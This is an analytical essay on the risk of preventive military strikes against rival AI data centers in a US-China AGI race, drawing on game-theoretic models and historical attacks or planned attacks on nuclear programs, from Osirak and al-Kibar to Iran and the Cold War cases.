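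Fearon also objects to arguments that assume a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on superintelligence everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since people could not trust even their own government with it. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion, but because he believes nobody could control such a system. Fearon instead treats the conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

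They share some of his doubts about preventive war and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

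Karl Mueller, in another essay in the volume, emphasizes what leaders believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government may attack if it thinks its rival will soon be capable of one. So Fearon could be right about AGI but wrong about the danger of war if his argument does not convince officials in Beijing or Washington. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another, and she thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because rivals cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal would also require competitors to be open when secrecy seemed most valuable to them.

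### Sabotage as a dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. It begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would be better off cooperating, which brings the highest economic growth. But each prefers to sabotage the other, whatever the other does, so both end up doing so. This result is more pessimistic than the mutual deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from MAIM.

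Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and powerful new weapons that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition less stable. This is unexpected for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. But that threat is much weaker if one country might win so completely that the other could never punish it.

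In the last version, Root adds shared dangers that accumulate as the race continues, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These can make cooperation worthwhile, at least on limiting the spread of AGI. The results depend on the values that Root assigns to each outcome, so they cannot show what the two governments will do. But in the models, the outcome depends heavily on whether leaders see AGI mainly as a prize or as a danger to both countries. "Sabotage" in the models does not have to mean bombing.

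### Whether restraint can be credible

If a state might attack because it fears what its rival will do with AGI, the rival could try to remove that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade its adversaries that it would not use an AI-enabled advantage to threaten their survival, even if it could. The paper calls such threats "trampling".

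They describe two kinds of measures. The first is costly signals, which are actions that would be harmful to a government with aggressive intentions. For example, a president might make a promise publicly so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. The second is what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible. Their practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing who controls the models inside the government. More speculative ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

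The main objection is again the commitment problem, in which an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its promise. Patell and Guest take this seriously. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a government that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and foreign countries can hardly punish a state that no longer needs them. American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary either, especially if they benefited from it. Intentions can also change if a new president takes office or the same president grows more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Pointing out that private companies develop American AI would not help much, because Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as part of American state power.

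Patell and Guest concede that the United States would find it very hard to make its restraint credible if everyone knew it was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. They are more hopeful about the uncertain conditions likely in practice. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 75 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it against them. These invented figures multiply to the 30 percent danger in the worked example. If American measures halved the last figure, the danger would fall to 15 percent, and even a strike that fully removed it would only break even if the strike carried a 15 percent risk of an equally harmful war. Partial reassurance could therefore be enough, and it might need to last only until China caught up.

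Some Americans will see this restraint as an undue concession. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Restraint would do less to ease the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, because even a government with peaceful intentions can lose control of its AI.

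A second remedy is to make attacks less useful. Burdette and Demelash recommend developing AI in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers if progress depends on very large amounts of computing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whether or not the country wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to MAIM's threats of attack.

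Making data centers more resilient can encourage an attack. Hardened sites take time to build, and a rival that expects them to be much harder to destroy next year has a reason to strike this year. Mueller also lists concealing AGI facilities among the ways to defeat an attack. But in Debs and Monteiro's model, such secrecy leads states to attack on suspicion, so a government that hides its data centers to protect them may make its rival more willing to bomb the ones it can find.

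## What attacks on nuclear facilities achieved

The closest historical parallel to bombing a data center to hold back a rival's AI is bombing a nuclear site to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars the two sides were fighting anyway. Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran since June 2025, are closer parallels because the nuclear program was a main reason for attacking.

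### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. They destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating, and Israel lost no aircraft. According to Fuhrmann, the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later estimated that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years.

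In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter (2005) argues that the attack on the Osirak reactor gained little or no time. Bomb makers use plutonium, which a reactor can produce, or highly enriched uranium. Estimates of how fast Osirak could have produced plutonium varied widely. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms of it, so dividing 5 kilograms by each estimated rate gives the shortest time to a first bomb.

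| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi program | 2 kg | 2 years 6 months |
| French | 4 kg | 1 year 3 months |
| Israelis | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

All of these figures assume that Iraq could have evaded inspection, which Reiter thinks very unlikely. French technicians worked at the site every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used extra fuel, and France, their supplier, could have stopped deliveries. *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) reports on documents that reveal secret French plans to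 keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who trusted the inspections less. They argued that Iraq could have kept inspectors out on a pretext, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. If they were right, the Israelis destroyed a real route to a bomb, rather than a reactor that would never have led to one, as Reiter argues.

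The raid also affected Iraq's intentions. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who worked from Iraqi sources, wrote in a 2010 op-ed that before June 1981 Iraq had no staff, budget or organization devoted to building nuclear weapons. Three months after the raid it set up a secret program with all three. *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Media Matters, 2011) quotes the passage. Reiter thinks it is an overstatement to say the weapons program began only after the raid, since Saddam Hussein had told his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb, but he agrees that Saddam's commitment grew. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and put him to work on a bomb.

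By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear program grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller increase, tenfold in both scientists and money, at Iraq's main nuclear site. Some of that growth might have happened without the raid, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s.

The new program was also much harder to watch. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so inspectors could confirm Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities, and design buildings they could repair quickly after an attack.

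Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid set off a secret weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, uranium enrichment. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best, emphasizes the second effect and notes that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq would not have had one by then anyway, because its scientists had not yet solved several bomb-design problems that would have arisen with either plutonium or uranium. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

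The Gulf War makes this dispute hard to settle. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, it might well have built a bomb within a few years, and Osirak would now be the standard example of a strike that backfired. The outcome was good for Israel partly because Iraq started a war nine years later for unrelated reasons. Braut-Hegghammer's middle position seems the best supported. It holds that the raid closed an observable route to a bomb and left Iraq determined to build one in secret.

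The raid did not lead to a wider war at the time. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not strike back. Libya wanted to retaliate against Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but they missed by a long way.

On June 19, 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487 on Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel had claimed self-defense, but the resolution condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It also recognized that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions. According to a memorandum in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*, President Reagan had approved a strategy for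 the Council meeting on June 12.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would let states enforce limits on AI by force, and they base the right to strike on self-defense. The Security Council rejected that argument when it condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the best-known comparable case. The condemnation had few consequences for Israel, though, so the precedent might not do much to deter a government considering a strike.

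### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the US Air Force could easily do so but refused, because bombing a country without warning or an announced reason "would create severe blowback."

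Syria did not retaliate for the strike, and few foreign leaders criticized Israel. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning what had stood there, and is not known to have tried to build another reactor. That does not prove the strike stopped it for good, since the civil war that began in 2011 left Syria in no position to run a nuclear program.

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor came closest of all the attacks to a complete success, and secrecy helped. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, and Israel did not officially admit to the bombing until 2018. The Syrian government could therefore stay out of a war it would probably have lost, without publicly accepting a humiliation. Neither side in an AI crisis could count on such secrecy. Customers and journalists would notice within minutes if a large commercial data center went offline, and satellite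 photographs would show the damage, so the owner's government would have to respond in public.

Syria also had only one reactor and relied on foreigners to build it. Fuhrmann makes a similar point about Iraq in 1981. In both countries, the whole program depended on a single site.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had several nuclear sites, its own scientists, and a large stock of enriched uranium, which has a higher share than natural uranium of the type that can sustain a chain reaction. Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent that bomb makers prefer.

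Iran's leaders had hoped that being close to a bomb would deter attacks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran instead became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025. Iran's leaders came to believe that showing off the program might invite an attack, so they tried to reduce tensions while quietly moving closer to a weapon. A government might face the same problem if its AI company announced that it was close to superintelligence, because the government would become more threatening before superintelligence gave it any means of defense.

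Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 by bombing nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting ended on June 24. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of the country's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

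Officials immediately disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. President Trump said they had "obliterated" it. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated a delay of many years. In early July the Pentagon estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

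These estimates differed partly because the officials were not all judging the same thing. A large enrichment industry could take years to rebuild, but a small hidden workshop could be enriching uranium within months. The workshop is enough for a country that wants a few bombs and already has uranium enriched to 60 percent. Trump and the Israeli government also wanted to show that the attack had succeeded. The intelligence agency was working from early evidence, and none of them could send anyone to inspect the sites.

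### The missing uranium

The main uncertainty is what happened to the stockpile. Grossi has said it could supply material for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Associated Press report *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, published by Castanet. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the war, but they have had no access to the bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan for well over a year.

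Inspections in Iran broke down in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on new inspection procedures, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. European governments had UN sanctions restored later that month. Iran then stopped carrying out the agreement and declared it void on November 20. Most of these dates come from a Persian text that the Iranian news site Tabnak published as the IAEA's latest report.

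That report, dated November 13, 2026, contains the newest findings. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors still cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown. The agency therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material to a weapons program, but it has not found that Iran did so.

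Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had stayed where it was before the war, near the uninspected plant at Isfahan. But the agency does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked.

The attack also failed to settle the conflict. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, but that war was fairly short. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, which Trump has long said was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Nuclear sites were attacked again, and Iran retaliated against targets that included commercial data centers in the Gulf. Intense fighting wound down in April, but no agreement followed. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council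 for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The second campaign came eight months after the first. If the first had delayed Iran by two years, the attackers either doubted that estimate or wanted more than a delay. Iran now says it cannot discuss a return to normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. The attackers want inspections to find out whether they need to attack, so neither side's condition can be met until the other's is.

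### What the statistical studies found

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration includes, for example, cases in which a leader authorized an attack that never took place or asked another country to help with one. Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a state is more likely to strike or seriously consider it when the two states have fought each other before, when the target is highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverge.

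In Fuhrmann and Kreps' main results, the estimated coefficient for earlier fighting is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain, as one would expect with so few attacks to study. In 2020, another team got the same numbers from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the theory behind it.

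They also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states. Fuhrmann's own case histories appear to contradict this. American officials decided against bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military losses, and India abandoned a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. The difference may arise partly because the study still counts a government as having considered an attack if it planned one and then gave it up for fear of the consequences.

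In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran. They judged an attack less likely than news coverage suggested, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Their judgment held until Israel attacked 13 years later. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024, so the open conflict missing in 2012 was at least partly present.

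On paper, the United States and China meet all three conditions. They fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is authoritarian. But the results fit an American strike on China better than a Chinese strike on the United States. Every country without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack was undemocratic, so the record has no case of an authoritarian state striking a democracy to keep it from getting the bomb. The nuclear cases are therefore a weaker guide to a Chinese strike on American data centers, which is the more plausible preventive strike while the United States leads in AI.

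In a companion study, the same two researchers examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Only two, Osirak and al-Kibar, came in peacetime, and both modestly delayed the target's program. The wartime attacks did worse because bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were.

The Allied campaign against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway shows how difficult attacks on nuclear facilities can be. Germany's reactor program depended on the plant, which made it an ideal target. But the first commando raid, in 1942, failed, and an air raid with hundreds of bombs in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. In 1991 the United States heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear facilities, but others survived, partly because American planners did not know they existed.

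In the study, the attacks that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, when it had few facilities and still needed foreign help. An attacker's legal case is also weakest at that stage, because the threat is still distant. Waiting for strong evidence of danger makes an attack easier to justify but less likely to work.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the country's nuclear program is. A country just beginning nuclear research may give up because starting again looks too expensive. A country partway to the bomb might give up or speed up its program. One that has mastered the whole process may speed up its program, because it can rebuild faster and its officials and scientists have a large investment to protect.

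The United States and China are at the advanced end of that scale in AI. Each has thousands of experienced engineers and many data centers, and their companies already sell AI products. Syria, by contrast, needed North Koreans to build its one reactor. Of the countries attacked, Iran is the closest match, but its nuclear program was far smaller and poorer than the American or Chinese AI industry.

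Nuclear equipment is probably harder to replace than AI chips, which weakens the comparison further. Reactors and enrichment centrifuges are scarce, specialized equipment with few legal buyers, so a country that loses them may be unable to replace them. France refused to rebuild Osirak even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for it. AI chips are commercial products made in large numbers, and a company that loses a data center may be able to rent or buy capacity elsewhere. Chinese companies could find this harder than American ones because export controls already limit which chips China can buy. Their losses could be especially hard to replace if foreign suppliers responded to a strike by cutting China off completely.

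Researchers keep their knowledge when a nuclear facility or data center is bombed. Iraqi scientists who had prepared to run a reactor turned to enriching uranium instead, and AI researchers could similarly turn to methods that need less computing. A model is also easier to save than a stock of uranium, because a developer that has the chips can run it from a single surviving copy. Iran's enriched uranium may have survived in tunnels or under rubble, but Iran cannot replace any that it lost by copying the rest.

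A short delay is more useful to an attacker in AI than in nuclear weapons. Nuclear programs take a decade or more, so losing a few months hardly matters. Chinese AI models are only six to nine months behind American ones, so a delay of similar length could decide which country reached a breakthrough first. Even a strike that caused only a few months' delay, as the attack on Iran did according to the leaked assessment, could be worth a great deal to a government that believed a few months' lead would be decisive. It would be worth much less if the other country could catch up by stealing the attacker's model.

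The attacks on Iraq and Iran left outsiders knowing less than before about what they feared most, and attacks on AI data centers would probably do the same. No inspectors visit AI data centers, so there are no inspections to lose. But outsiders learn a good deal from published models, research papers and companies' public plans for new sites, and a government whose data center had just been bombed would have strong reason to stop their publication.

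The record is least helpful on escalation. Israel chose targets that could do little to retaliate, since Iraq was fighting another war and Syria was weak. Iran was the strongest of the three, and its conflict with Israel and the United States grew into the longest war. None of the three had a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann's survey includes only one attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, Iraq's failed missile fire at Dimona during a war that Iraq was already losing. There is no completed attack on nuclear facilities in the United States or China to study, only plans, such as those that American and Soviet leaders considered against China's nuclear program in the 1960s.

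## Strikes on great powers' nuclear programs that were planned and not carried out

American officials considered attacking the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, China's in 1963 and 1964, and North Korea's in 1994. Soviet officials threatened to attack China's in 1969. None of these attacks took place. North Korea was not a great power, but it could shell Seoul, the capital of an American ally. These four cases resemble a US-China crisis over AI more than Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria do, because Iraq and Syria could do little to retaliate.

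### The Soviet bomb

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project that built the bombs, argued in 1946 that a realistic government would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic bombs before that country became a threat.

The United States lacked the means to fight a preventive war against the Soviet Union without heavy losses. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers under Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. That would not force a surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe, so a preventive war would have exposed America's allies there to invasion. The CIA also overestimated how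 much time was left. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some American officers and officials thought preventive war was more urgent, but the test also made such a war riskier. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war, partly because Americans would find it repugnant and partly because the Soviet Union could still overrun most of Eurasia after an atomic attack. That summer Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned the idea. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

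### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

In the best-documented case, the United States studied an attack on China's nuclear facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified records. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. His arms control director, William Foster, recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

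Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as mere talk, but the records, though incomplete, show planning as well. Atomic Energy Commission chairman Glenn Seaborg's diary entry on a June 1963 White House meeting includes a passage about an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) notes that the State Department's published record of the meeting omits that passage.

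In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. The list ranged from propaganda and blockades to air attacks on nuclear facilities and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But the chiefs' acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic". China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it, and an American attack carried a strong risk of retaliation and escalation. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender.

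Kennedy hoped for Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear program because the Soviet Union and China had quarreled. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Burr and Richelson think he may also have wanted to repair relations with China, and that a leak about cooperation with the United States would have ruined his standing among other communists. Kennedy had considered offering to drop a planned NATO nuclear force that the Soviets disliked in exchange for their cooperation, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

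Planning continued without the Soviets. Taiwan's government, which still hoped to retake the mainland, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear complex at Baotou without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

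### What a Chinese bomb would change

In 1963, after officials had already begun planning ways to stop the Chinese bomb, State Department planner Robert Johnson wrote the first detailed study of its likely effects. He concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. The United States could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would probably use nuclear weapons first only if their territory were under serious attack. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

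In April 1964 Robert Johnson completed a second study, on attacking China's nuclear program. He saw benefits, since destroying the program would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from wanting one. But he thought American intelligence might not know of every important site. An attack might delay the program by four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn the United States.

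He thought other countries might accept an attack that enforced a worldwide arms control agreement. But China would probably have tested a bomb before anyone finished negotiating the agreement. The AI treaties that MIRI has drafted could also come too late, if a country made its breakthrough before the treaty took effect.

Bundy thought the State Department underrated the political effects of a Chinese bomb. He wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson say it is unclear whether he supported an attack or just more analysis.

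On September 15, 1964, Bundy, Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone agreed that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, approved their advice the same day. He wanted to avoid a war with China and was running for election as the candidate of peace. His advisers left open the possibility of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, or of acting jointly with the Soviets. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted.

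China tested its bomb on October 16. The CIA had said in August that a test was unlikely before 1965, and on October 15 it still expected one within the next six to eight months. Its analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium and had mistaken Baotou for the site of a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson's study had described as perhaps impossible to complete. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

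The analysts misread their satellite photographs because they had the wrong idea of how China would build its first bomb. An attacker trying to stop an AI breakthrough could make a similar mistake by watching the largest training cluster while the decisive advance came from a better method running on a smaller one.

### Moscow's threats in 1969

By 1969 China had a rudimentary nuclear force. On March 2 its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) argues that Mao Zedong meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but the Soviets took it as aggression. They struck back, proposed talks, and began hinting at nuclear attack. In June Soviet bombers moved east and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities.

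On August 18, 1969, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials put similar questions to communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy. The State Department thought an attack much less likely than not. Its analysts reasoned that the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China could rebuild, and that an attack might lead to a long war. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took the question more seriously. "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly," he wrote on a memo that Burr (2001) includes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*.

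Nobody outside Moscow knew whether the Soviets were preparing to attack or trying to frighten China into negotiating, and Burr notes that the answer may be in Soviet archives. In 2010 a Chinese magazine reported that the United States had stopped the attack by threatening nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson finds no support for this in the available records, which show that Washington chose to stay neutral.

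China had ignored the threats in Soviet broadcasts, but took them seriously once the CIA's director told reporters in late August that Moscow was sounding out other governments. It agreed to border talks, but its leaders then came to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has done so.

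The threats led China to negotiate, but they did not end its nuclear program, and they raised the risk of accidental nuclear war. A government planning to bomb a data center would probably want to ask its allies first how they would react. If the target learned of these talks, as China did, it could copy its models to other sites and put its armed forces on alert before the attacker had decided whether to strike.

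### Yongbyon, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, enough to yield plutonium for five or six bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry had a plan to destroy the site. Unlike the planners of 1963, the Pentagon knew where the main target was and was confident it could destroy it. But North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for a bomb or two, and an attack on Yongbyon could not destroy plutonium hidden elsewhere.

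The bigger problem was the war that might follow. That month Perry and his commanders gave President Clinton an estimate that the first 90 days of fighting in Korea would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, not counting North Koreans or civilians. General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, thought a full-scale war could kill a million people and do a trillion dollars of economic damage. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, opposed an attack.

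Perry preferred sanctions, backed by more troops, though North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On June 16 Clinton's advisers were discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea was willing to freeze its program. The resulting agreement halted plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years. The halt was longer than the four or five years Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

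### Why leaders considered an attack and held back

Leaders considered attacking because they expected the rival's weapon to change the balance of power and thought they were running out of time to stop it. They also considered it because the programs looked small enough to destroy, as Kennedy's remark about "a couple" of facilities suggests. American officials also worried that a Chinese or North Korean bomb might lead neighbors to want their own. That fear was reasonable, since India tested a nuclear device ten years after China did.

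Similar arguments against attacking recur in these cases, but their importance varied. Incomplete intelligence mattered most in the Chinese case and least at Yongbyon. Expected retaliation was a reason for restraint every time, and probably the main one in 1994. Allies in Europe and Korea objected or stood to suffer, but Taiwan's government pressed for an attack on China. American officials also hoped for Soviet help in 1964, and the case for bombing became much weaker when the Soviet Union refused.

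The clearest case of the United States judging that it could live with a rival's nuclear weapons was China in 1964. In 1994 the Clinton administration was unwilling to accept a North Korean arsenal, but it held off on a strike because it found another way to stop plutonium production, at least for a time. A leader who considers a rival's AI intolerable may therefore need a workable alternative to a strike more than reassurance.

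Four cases are too few to show that restraint is the rule. If each had independently carried a one in three chance of an attack, the chance of no attacks at all would have been about 20 percent. Luck also played a part. Kennedy died before the State Department had finished weighing an attack on China, and nobody knows what he would have decided. Carter's call came while officials were discussing steps that might themselves have started a war. Restraint was also sometimes provisional. In November 1964, after China tested a nuclear weapon, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that Chinese nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam.

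### If the lead looked permanent

Robert Johnson's argument for living with a Chinese bomb depended on American superiority. China could hurt its neighbors, but the United States could still destroy China. President Johnson could also wait, because an attack would remain possible if China later became aggressive. A leader who expected a rival's AI to bring irreversible dominance would reject both points, because the rival might soon be able to disarm everyone else and there would be no later chance to act. The leader would also have little reason to trust the rival's promises of good behavior, since nothing could hold the rival to them once it was dominant (the commitment problem).

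In each of the four cases, the country considering an attack had the stronger nuclear force. If China considered attacking American data centers to prevent a breakthrough, it would be the weaker side in AI and probably in nuclear weapons too. Its leaders would find it harder than President Johnson did to believe that waiting would work in their favor.

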